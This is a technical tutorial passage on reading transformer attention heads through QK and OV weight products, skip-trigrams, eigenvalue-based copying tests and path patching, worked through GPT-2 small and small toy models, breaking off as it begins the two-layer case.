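# Tracing information through transformer attention heads with QK and OV circuits and path patching

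## What a transformer layer does to its token vectors

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments (tokens) and predicts the next one. Almost all large language models are transformers. Most of the arithmetic inside a transformer treats each token separately, but small components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. Explaining how a model arrived at a prediction therefore requires finding out what its attention heads carried, and where. Two methods are used together to do this. The first multiplies out a head's weight matrices to get a QK (query-key) matrix, which shows which tokens the head attends to, and an OV (output-value) matrix, which shows what it passes on. The second, path patching, changes the signal along chosen routes through a running model and measures how much the prediction changes.

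Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out the QK and OV method for toy models of at most two layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, noting that much of the mathematics was already known. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to trace how a small but real language model picks the right name to end a sentence. Their version followed the influence of one head on other heads or on the output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended it to any set of routes from input to output in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares models trained in different languages, calls path patching the field's "most standard and widely-accepted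 technique".

### From text to vectors

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, the smallest of four models that Radford, Wu and colleagues trained at OpenAI and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it because so much is already known about its parts.

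Take a prompt that opens with "After John and Mary went to the store," and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It comes from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for an open-source library of interpretability tools. The sensible continuation is "Mary". The prompt becomes 17 tokens: a marker for the start of the text, then one token for each word and one for the comma. (A word's leading space belongs to its token. Rarer words often split into several.)

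The token embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. The model looks up the column for each token and adds a 768-number vector that depends only on the token's position. So the two occurrences of "John", at positions 3 and 11, start with the same token vector but different position vectors.

From here on the model keeps one 768-dimensional vector per position, the residual stream. Each layer changes it by addition and nothing else. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ when a layer begins, then

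$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} o_i^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i' + \text{MLP}(x_i'),$$

where $o_i^h$ is the output of head $h$ at that position and the MLP is a component described below. In the usual shorthand, a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

Each component's contribution is easy to track because the outputs are added together. Ignoring some constant bias terms, the vector at the last position after the last layer is a sum of 158 vectors: a token embedding, a position embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. An early head's output is still in that sum unless a later component added something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do cancel earlier outputs.

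The summed residual stream is hard to interpret directly. Its individual coordinates need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The stream also carries output from many more neurons than it has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, the MLP layers have 36,864 neurons in total, 48 for each dimension. The analysis therefore focuses more on what individual components add, and on the matrices that connect them, than on the stream as a whole.

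### One attention head, step by step

A head has four weight matrices of its own. Call the position that receives information the destination, $i$, and a position it might attend to a source, $j$. A destination can attend to itself and to earlier positions only. With vectors written as columns, the head computes:

| Step | Formula | Size in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Query, at the destination | $q_i = W_Q x_i$ | $W_Q$ is 64 × 768, $q_i$ has 64 entries |
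| Key, at each source | $k_j = W_K x_j$ | $W_K$ is 64 × 768, $k_j$ has 64 entries |
| Score | $s_{ij} = q_i^T k_j / \sqrt{64}$ | one number per pair of positions |
| Attention pattern | $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$ | weights that sum to 1 for each destination |
| Value, at each source | $v_j = W_V x_j$ | $W_V$ is 64 × 768, $v_j$ has 64 entries |
| Result | $r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$ | 64 entries |
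| Output | $o_i = W_O r_i$ | $W_O$ is 768 × 64, $o_i$ has 768 entries |

The fourth row is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. In a hypothetical example, the destination is the final "to", the only sources are "Mary" and the two occurrences of "John", and the dot products $q_i^T k_j$ are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result vector is then 0.67 times the value vector of "Mary", plus 0.24 and 0.09 times the value vectors of the two occurrences of "John".

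Without the division, the first weight would have been 0.9997. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, explains why raw dot products tend to be large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors has variance 64, so values above 8 or below −8 are common. Many interpretability papers omit the division from their formulas, which is equivalent to including the factor of 1/8 in $W_Q$.

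Queries and keys affect the output only through the weights $A_{ij}$, and values have no effect on those weights. Substituting the steps into one another leaves just two products of matrices:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\, x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j,$$

with $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, the QK matrix, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the OV matrix. Both are 768 × 768. (GPT-2 also adds bias vectors at several of these steps, which the formulas omit.)

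### Why the heads of a layer simply add

Textbook descriptions put the last step differently. In *Attention Is All You Need* the model lays the result vectors of all heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by a single output matrix, which looks as though it mixes the heads together. It doesn't. In GPT-2 small twelve results of 64 entries make a vector of 768, and the big output matrix is 768 × 768. Cut that matrix into twelve blocks of 64 columns and the rules of matrix multiplication give

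$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r_i^1 \\ \vdots \\ r_i^{12} \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r_i^1 + \cdots + W_O^{12} r_i^{12}.$$

Each block of the output matrix multiplies only one head's result. Suppose two heads produce the single numbers 5 and 2, and the output matrix has columns (1, 2) and (3, 0). Multiplying the stacked results gives (11, 10). Multiplying each head's result separately gives (5, 10) and (6, 0), which also sum to (11, 10). Elhage and colleagues note that programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. The sum can be more convenient for theory. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) starts from the stacked form, merges the value and output matrices, and arrives at a sum of single-head models.

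Each head makes its own identifiable contribution to the residual stream, which an experimenter can delete or replace without changing the contributions of the other heads in that layer. Heads in the same layer cannot influence one another, since they all read the stream before any of them writes to it. Their effects on the prediction don't necessarily add up, however, because later layers apply softmax and other nonlinear functions to the sum of their contributions. Replacing two heads together can therefore have a much larger or smaller effect than the two separate replacements would suggest.

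### MLP layers and layer normalisation

After the heads have written to the stream, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a 3,072 × 768 matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function called GeLU to each of the 3,072 resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a 768 × 3,072 matrix to return to the stream's width. GeLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones almost to zero. Because GeLU is nonlinear, an MLP does not reduce to a single matrix the way a head's value and output matrices do.

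Any account of a model in terms of heads alone is limited because it leaves out the MLPs. In each layer of GPT-2 small, attention has about 2.4 million weights (the equivalent of four 768 × 768 matrices) and the MLP has about 4.7 million. This matches Elhage and colleagues' figure that MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They concede that even the remaining third overstates how much can be understood without MLPs, since many heads interact with them.

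Layer normalisation stands between the stream and whatever reads from it. Radford and colleagues put one at the input of every attention layer and every MLP, and another before the final output, 25 in all for GPT-2 small. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it, the operation on a vector $z$ is

$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

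where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Strictly, then, the $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the head's formulas are normalised copies of the stream. Everything here except the division by $\sigma$ is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which one can merge into the neighbouring weights. The division has an odd consequence. If every contribution to the stream doubled in size, the heads would read exactly the same thing as before, so what matters is a component's size relative to everything else in the sum. Reading real weights takes some corrections for this, and newer models such as Llama 2 use a variant that skips the subtraction of the mean.

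### Logits

At the end the model normalises the last position's vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, of size 50,257 × 768. The product is one number for each vocabulary entry, its logit, and softmax over all the logits gives probabilities. For the prompt about the bottle of milk, TransformerLens reports:

| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18.09 | 70.07% |
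| the | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| John | 15.35 | 4.54% |

Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", called the logit difference, is 2.74 here, so the ratio of their probabilities is about $e^{2.74} \approx 15.5$.

The logit difference deliberately measures only part of the task. A model has to predict that a name should come next, as opposed to "the" or "them", and also which name, and the logit difference measures only the second. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time, yet the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, gives an accuracy of 79.7%. I don't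 think this contradicts the 99.3% figure, because it is harder for the right name to beat every other token than to beat one other name.

The logits that rank "Mary" first come from the vector at position 17, where the token is "to", but the name entered the model at position 5. The MLPs, the normalisations and the unembedding all work on one position at a time, so at least one attention head must have moved information about "Mary" to the right, perhaps in several steps.

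### Notation in other papers

Authors differ on whether to write vectors as rows or columns and on how to orient the weight matrices, so the same symbol can denote a matrix in one paper and its transpose in another. This report uses the convention of Elhage and colleagues, in which vectors are columns and the destination goes on the left of $W_{QK}$ and the source on the right.

| Work | QK product | OV product | Compared with the convention here |
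|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | $W_Q^T W_K$ | $W_O W_V$ | identical |
| Wang and colleagues | $W_Q W_K^T$ | $W_O W_V$ | same matrices; $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have shape 768 × 64 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | $W_Q W_K^T$ | $W_V W_O$ | same QK matrix, transposed OV matrix |
| *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* | $K^T Q$ | none (one number as output) | transposed QK matrix |

Misreading a transposed QK matrix swaps the token that attends with the token it attends to, and the wrong answer can look plausible. In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) warn that the row vectors in Ferrando and colleagues' primer confuse mathematicians. Some papers use both row and column conventions. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), for example, uses columns for single tokens and rows for whole sequences, with transposes to reconcile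 them. It is safest to check the shapes and then see which side the destination's vector multiplies.

### Two meanings of "circuit"

The word "circuit" is used in two senses here. For Elhage and colleagues, a head's "QK circuit" or "OV circuit" is a product of weight matrices, usually multiplied out to the vocabulary so that each entry corresponds to a pair of tokens. Every head has such products, even if it does nothing useful. Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subset of the model's components and connections that is responsible for some behaviour, such as the 26 heads they hold responsible for completing the sentence with "Mary". A circuit in this sense is a hypothesis that can be wrong. Below, "circuit" on its own has this second meaning, and the matrix products are called the "token-level QK circuit" and "token-level OV circuit".

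### Reading weights and intervening

The two meanings correspond to two kinds of evidence. Weights can be examined without running the model. One can use $W_{OV}$ to calculate what a head would write if it attended to "Mary", in this prompt or any other. But the calculation doesn't show whether the head does attend there, or whether anything later in the model uses what it writes. Weights can also be misleading, because a head may have a weight of zero for some token merely because another head already does that job, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

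In an intervention, the experimenter starts from a particular run, replaces a head's output with the one it produces on a prompt with different names, lets the rest of the model recompute, and measures the logit difference. If the difference collapses, the replaced signal mattered to the prediction on that prompt. This result doesn't show what the signal contained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use "localisation" in this limited sense, to mean finding which parts of a network matter without determining what those parts compute. They also count the choice of dataset as part of the behaviour under study, because a head that matters for sentences about two people and a bottle of milk may do something else in source code.

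## Splitting a head into where it looks and what it writes

The formula $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ gives a head's output at one position. Elhage and colleagues use a tensor product to write the output at all positions at once. The notation takes some getting used to, but it makes a whole model easy to multiply out.

### Multiplying across positions and within vectors

Lay the vectors of the 17-token prompt about the bottle of milk side by side. They form a table with 17 columns of 768 numbers each. A 17 × 17 matrix can mix the columns, so that each position's new vector is a weighted sum of the old ones. A matrix with 768 columns can transform each vector by itself, with no regard to the other positions. The tensor product $A \otimes W$ does both, with $A$ working across positions and $W$ within each vector:

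$$\big((A \otimes W)\,x\big)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j.$$

To do only one of the two, put the identity matrix, Id, in the other slot.

Suppose there are two positions, with vectors (1, 2) and (3, 0). Let $A$ leave the first position alone and give the second the average of both, and let $W$ swap the two entries of a vector. Mixing first gives (1, 2) and (2, 1), and swapping then gives (2, 1) and (1, 2). Swapping first gives (2, 1) and (0, 3), and mixing then gives (2, 1) and (1, 2) again. The order makes no difference, which is a special case of the mixed-product property:

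$$(P \otimes Q)(R \otimes S) = PR \otimes QS.$$

The left-hand factors multiply each other, and so do the right-hand ones. (As an ordinary matrix, $A \otimes W$ acts on all 17 vectors stacked into one column of 13,056 numbers, and its block in row $i$ and column $j$ is $A_{ij}W$. Nobody needs to build it.)

A head computes values, mixes them across positions, and multiplies the results by its output matrix. Written from right to left, that is

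$$\begin{aligned}
h(x) &= (\text{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \text{Id})\,(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x \\
&= (A \otimes W_O)\,(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x \\
&= (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line merges the first two brackets, since $\text{Id}\cdot A = A$ and $W_O \cdot \text{Id} = W_O$. The third merges the rest in the same way. $A$ now describes all the movement between positions, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ describes all the changes to the content. McCormick (2025) calls the vector $W_{OV}x_j$ the "message" of token $j$, a term borrowed from graph neural networks. The message is the same for every later token that receives it, and only its weight varies.

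The scores that determine $A$ can be written without a tensor product. Before the division by 8, a score is $q_i^T k_j = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$. This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the destination vector $x_i$ when the source vector $x_j$ is fixed, and vice versa.

Of GPT-2's query, key and value biases, only the query bias affects a head's attention pattern. It adds $b_Q^T W_K x_j$ to each score. This term depends only on the source, so a head can favour certain sources whatever the destination is. The key bias adds the same amount to every score in a destination's row, which doesn't change the softmax. The value bias adds a constant to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one.

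### Why only the products matter

In GPT-2 small, $W_{OV}$ has 589,824 entries, but it is the product of two matrices with only 49,152 entries each. Its rank is at most 64, because everything the head passes on goes through a 64-dimensional value vector. The head's output therefore lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and a source vector can change in at least 704 independent directions without changing the output of $W_{OV}$. Two heads can use separate subspaces and so avoid interacting at all.

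$W_{QK}$ has rank 64 at most for the same reason. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple pieces, rewrites the score as

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each term compares one direction in the destination's vector with one direction in the source's, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of the comparison. Each of the head's scores is therefore a sum of at most 64 such comparisons.

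The separate matrices are much less meaningful than their products. Doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ changes all the queries and keys but none of the scores. More generally, for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $S$, replacing $W_Q$ with $SW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(S^{-1})^T W_K$ leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged. $W_V$ and $W_O$ can likewise be changed without changing their product. So an individual entry of a query has no meaning of its own, and a head with longer keys than another doesn't necessarily attend more strongly. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues treat queries, keys and values as intermediate results in computing the two products.

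Software that runs the model keeps the two factors of $W_{OV}$ separate, because multiplying a vector by the full matrix takes six times as many multiplications as applying the factors one after the other, with a 64-number vector in between.

### A three-token example

Take a model with a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and let the embedding and unembedding both be the identity matrix. A is then the vector (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). There are no position vectors and no normalisation. The model has a single head of dimension 1, so the divisor in the scores is $\sqrt{1} = 1$, and its weights are

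$$W_Q = [0\;\;0\;\;1], \quad W_K = [\ln 8\;\;0\;\;0], \quad W_V = [1\;\;0\;\;0], \quad W_O = [0\;\;3\;\;0]^T.$$

On the input "A B C", the last token has query 1. For each source it could attend to, the head computes:

| Source | Key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention | Value | Attention × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ln 8 | 2.08 | 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
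| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 0.8, and multiplying it by $W_O$ gives the output (0, 2.4, 0), so the head adds 2.4 to the logit of B. The residual stream still holds C's own vector, which adds 1 to the logit of C. The final logits are 0, 2.4 and 1, and the model gives B a probability of about 75%.

The two products show the same thing without any input:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \ln 8 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

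In $W_{QK}$, the row is the destination and the column is the source, so the one nonzero entry means C attends to A. In $W_{OV}$, the row is the output and the column is again the source, so attending to A raises B.

You need both matrices to know what the head does. On "B B C", the last token attends equally to all three positions, so a plot of the attention pattern would show plenty of activity, but the head writes nothing because the values of B and C are zero. Elhage and colleagues found that heads often attend to some token by default when nothing in the text matches what they respond to. They therefore scale each attention weight by the length of the source's value vector before plotting it. Scaling by the length of $W_{OV}x_j$ is safer, since the value vector depends on how the weights happen to be divided between $W_V$ and $W_O$.

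### Holding the attention pattern fixed

The formula $(A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$ is not linear in $x$, because $A$ also depends on $x$. In the example, doubling the vector of token A doubles its score to $2\ln 8$, so its attention weight becomes 64/66, or about 0.97. Its value also doubles, so the head now adds 5.8 to the logit of B, whereas a linear function would add 4.8.

Elhage and colleagues get around this with a thought experiment in which one runs the model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and forcing the model to use those patterns on the second, whatever vectors it receives. With $A$ frozen at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, doubling the vector of A does add exactly 4.8. In an attention-only model (one without MLPs), with normalisation left out, freezing all the patterns makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, so one can split them exactly into a contribution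 from each source token through each head.

That split is valid for the prompt that produced the patterns. It measures how much of B's logit came from A through this head on this run, but it doesn't predict the effect of replacing A with another token, because the real model would recompute the attention pattern.

### Expanding a one-layer model

Consider an attention-only model with one layer. It embeds the tokens, adds the outputs of its heads to the stream, and unembeds. As a product of three factors, with the latest step on the left, that is

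$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E),$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

A product with one factor per layer has become a sum with one term per path from input to output. A one-layer model with twelve heads has thirteen terms, one for each head and one for the direct path that skips them. Deeper models also have terms for paths through several heads.

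The direct path has the identity matrix in the position slot, so it carries nothing from one token to another and can only predict the next token from the current one. If a model had no heads, its best option would be to make $W_U W_E$ approximate the logarithms of the frequencies with which one token follows another. In a model with heads, Elhage and colleagues find that the direct path often fills in word pairs that broader grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Because the direct path predicts the next token, we shouldn't expect the unembedding to undo the embedding. In the three-token model it does, so the direct path predicts that C follows C.

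For each head there are two matrices to read:

$$\text{token-level QK circuit: } W_E^T W_{QK}\, W_E, \qquad \text{token-level OV circuit: } W_U W_{OV}\, W_E.$$

Each entry of the QK circuit is the score with which one token attends to another. Each entry of the OV circuit is the amount that full attention to a source token adds to an output token's logit. In the three-token example, the two circuits equal $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ because the embedding and unembedding are identity matrices.

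Position needs separate treatment. If a position vector $p_i$ joins each token vector $e_i$, the score becomes $(e_i + p_i)^T W_{QK}\,(e_j + p_j)$, which has four parts, and the token-level QK circuit covers only $e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$. Elhage and colleagues trained models that add position vectors just before computing queries and keys, so that position affects the pattern and never the messages. Even so, a few heads in their one-layer models attended mainly by position, for example to the current or the previous token. (Rotary schemes, common in newer models, make the QK product itself depend on the distance between the tokens.)

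Layer normalisation is easy to handle at this depth. If the stream holds only token vectors when the heads read it, one can normalise the columns of $W_E$ in advance. The final normalisation then rescales all thirteen terms at a position by the same factor, so their relative sizes don't change. An MLP after the heads is a bigger obstacle, but the expansion still gives the input to each neuron. With $W_I$ as the MLP's first matrix, $W_I W_E$ gives each token's direct effect on that input, and $W_I W_{OV}^h W_E$ gives its effect through head $h$. The expansion can't continue past the neurons' inputs because GeLU is not linear.

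### Reading skip-trigrams

A head's two circuits share the source token, and together they link three tokens: an earlier source, the destination, and the output that follows the destination. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram and write it as "A … BC". The three-token model has only one, "A … CB", in which an earlier A makes B more likely to follow when C is the current token.

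You can list a real head's skip-trigrams by picking a source token and reading its column in each circuit. The QK column gives the destinations that attend to the token, and the OV column gives the outputs it raises. The scores in a QK column can't be compared directly, because softmax works on each destination's row separately. A row of scores of 10, 10 and 10 gives the same attention as a row of 0, 0 and 0, so an entry is large or small only relative to the rest of its row. Elhage and colleagues see no clearly right way to put different rows on one scale.

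Many of these skip-trigrams are easy to understand once one knows how the tokeniser splits text. It has a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Another skip-trigram raises the logit of "nes" after "K" when "Israel" appears earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Pasting skip-trigrams into a search engine and reading the autocompletions helped to interpret them.

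A single head can't tune its skip-trigrams one by one. Its contribution for source $a$, destination $b$ and output $c$ is a product of an attention weight that depends on $a$ and $b$ and an OV entry that depends on $a$ and $c$. There is no factor that depends on $b$ and $c$ together. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose that "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 and "at" with weight 0.4, and that the OV entries for "keep" are 2 for "mind" and 3 for "bay". (The numbers are invented.) The head then adds:

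| Current token | to "mind" | to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and it raises "in bay" more than "in mind". No choice of positive numbers avoids this, because both rows are multiples of the same pair. The direct path can correct the error because it depends on the current token and the output together. A second head can also correct it.

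Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this sort, and they suppose that the head still helps on balance. They didn't measure how much the errors worsen a model's predictions. Still, it's a nice result, because a model that suggests "in bay" would look confused from its output alone, and the weights show exactly why it does this.

### Testing a head for copying

For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token-level circuit has around 2.5 billion entries, and a one-layer model with twelve heads has 24 circuits. That is too many entries to read, so researchers need summary statistics. Elhage and colleagues most wanted to detect copying, where attending to a token raises that token's logit. Most heads in their one-layer models seemed to use much of their capacity for copying.

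Eigenvalues help show whether a head promotes the tokens it attends to. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, if $Mv = \lambda v$. When $M$ is a token-level OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive $\lambda$ means that attending to this combination raises its own logits. Usually $v$ has both positive and negative entries, so it describes two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. When $\lambda$ is positive, each group promotes its own members and suppresses the other's.

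The 50,257 × 50,257 matrix never has to exist in memory, where it would take up about 10 gigabytes. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the procedure is:

1. Compute the two narrow factors $L = W_U W_O$, of size 50,257 × 64, and $R = W_V W_E$, of size 64 × 50,257. The OV circuit is $LR$.
2. Multiply them in the other order. $RL$ is only 64 × 64, and its nonzero eigenvalues are those of $LR$. (If $LRv = \lambda v$, then multiplying both sides by $R$ gives $RL(Rv) = \lambda (Rv)$.) All the other eigenvalues of $LR$ are zero.
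3. Divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative.
4. Check the diagonal of $LR$, which holds each token's effect on its own logit. Each entry takes one row of $L$ and one column of $R$, or 64 multiplications.
5. For a sample of tokens, compute the whole column of $LR$ and see whether the token raises itself more than it raises any other.

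For the three-token head, $L$ is $[0\;\;3\;\;0]^T$ and $R$ is $[1\;\;0\;\;0]$, so $RL = 0$. $LR$ therefore has no nonzero eigenvalues, and its diagonal is all zeros because the head turns A into B and copies nothing. Changing $W_O$ to $[3\;\;0\;\;0]^T$ makes $RL = 3$ and gives a score of 1.

Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case they come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, applies the score to a tiny model's QK circuits as well. One head there has main eigenvalues of about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i. Each complex eigenvalue has absolute value 2.8, so the score is (−5.2 + 4.6) / (5.2 + 5.6), which is about −0.06. Adhikari calls this score the "fraction of positive eigenvalues", which is misleading because the score can be negative.

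The shortcut of swapping the factors works for eigenvalues and the trace (the sum of the diagonal), but not for singular values or the overall size of a matrix. In the three-token example, $LR$ contains a 3, while $RL$ is zero. Elhage and colleagues once used the shortcut where it fails, which spoiled a diagram of how strongly heads feed into one another, and they later published a correction. To find singular values, *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* decomposes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately and combines the pieces into a head-sized matrix with the same singular values as the full product. This saves a lot of computation in a model like Llama 3.1 405B, whose stream has 16,384 dimensions. The TransformerLens class *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* stores a product as its two factors and computes eigenvalues, norms and singular values from them.

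Elhage and colleagues found with the eigenvalue test that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a strong majority of positive ones is unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers reached the same view by reading the circuits' entries by hand.

It isn't proof of copying, though. Consider this OV circuit for two tokens:

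$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ -3 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so it gets the maximum score of 1. But attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2, as the second column shows. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), are only about 11 degrees apart. When a matrix's eigenvectors are far from perpendicular, its effect on them is a poor guide to its effect on single tokens. The eigenvalues sum to the trace, so positive eigenvalues still guarantee that the diagonal is positive on average. Elhage and colleagues call this "copying on average".

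The diagonal alone can also mislead. The matrix with rows (1, 5) and (5, 1) has a positive diagonal, yet each token raises the other five times as much as itself. Its eigenvalues are 6 and −4, which give a score of only 0.2. It makes sense to run all the checks and, when they disagree, to look at some of the columns directly.

What counts as copying is also somewhat unclear. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the tokens themselves. This information helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Wang and colleagues use a different test for the heads that copy names in GPT-2 small, based on the names each head promotes. Every test of this kind covers only the OV side, and even a head with a perfect copying matrix copies nothing useful into a position that doesn't attend to a relevant token.

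### How far this explains a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues say they understand a one-layer model the way one understands a giant linear regression or a large database. They see no mystery left in the algorithm, since every parameter now relates to particular tokens, but it is far too large for anyone to hold in their head.

The comparison with a regression is too generous. Each input to a regression contributes its own term regardless of the other inputs, but a head's attention weights sum to one, so raising the weight on one token lowers the total weight on the others. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in an aside that the attention pattern depends on every token up to the destination, but they interpret each skip-trigram as if it were independent of the others.

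Add a fourth token, D, to the three-token model. Give it a key of ln 791 and a value of zero. D's column in the OV circuit is then all zeros, so there is no skip-trigram by which D affects any output. Yet on "A D C" the attention weight on A is 8/(8 + 791 + 1), or 0.01, and the head adds 0.03 to B's logit where it added 2.4 before. D has switched the head off. The effect on B's logit for four inputs is:

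| First token | Second token B | Second token D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

No list of skip-trigram effects reproduces this head, even though we know all its weights. In such a list, each earlier token contributes a fixed amount, so the two diagonals of this table would have equal sums, even if the amounts depended on position. The sums are 2.4 and 0.03.

A trained model could plausibly use this. If a head's skip-trigrams help in news articles but do harm in source code, the head might attend strongly to programming keywords and write nothing for them, which would draw its attention away from other tokens in code. Someone who went through only its largest skip-trigrams would miss that. Whether the entry for A matters depends on which other tokens tend to appear alongside A, and the weights don't contain that information. The weights allow an exact calculation for any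 given prompt, but summarising the model's behaviour across prompts takes some knowledge of the text it will process.

We can check such things in a small model that Adhikari trained on a simplified version of the task of naming the right person. Each input has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker, and the model must name the person who appears only once. After "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". There are six names and 60 possible inputs. With one layer, two heads of dimension 4, and no MLP or normalisation, the model got every input right. With only one head, it gave each of the two names a probability of about one half.

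Skip-trigrams can solve this task if they use position, although Adhikari describes it as beyond their reach. They can add 1 to the logit of each of the first two names and subtract 1 from the logit of the third. On "John Mary John", that leaves Mary at 1 and John and every absent name at 0. A single head fails because attention weights are never negative, so one OV matrix can't both raise and lower the same name's logit. Without positions, no sum that treats all names alike can work, because one mention of a name would have to raise its logit and a second mention would have to lower it. When Adhikari trained the two-head model without position vectors, its accuracy fell to about 70%.

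The heads Adhikari found don't quite follow the additive rule. The first attends to the first two names whatever they are, and it raises both. The second attends to the third name and to whichever earlier name differs from it, so its attention pattern changes with the input, and its output mostly separates the right name from the wrong one. He also infers roles for the two heads from the eigenvalues of their QK circuits, where the second scores −0.65. That evidence seems weak, because those circuits leave out position, and the first head attends to the same places even when all the names share one averaged embedding. Also, only the final marker's row of the QK circuit can affect the answer, while the eigenvalues depend on all eight rows. The heads' attention patterns and outputs on actual inputs are much better evidence for the division of labour.

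## Following a signal from one head to another

Heads in the same layer can't use each other's outputs, but heads in a second layer can use those of the first, so part of an earlier head's effect on the prediction can pass through a later one. Elhage and colleagues track these indirect effects by expanding the deeper model into paths, as they did with the one-layer model.

### Counting the paths

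An attention-only model with two layers, again without normalisation, has one more factor than before:

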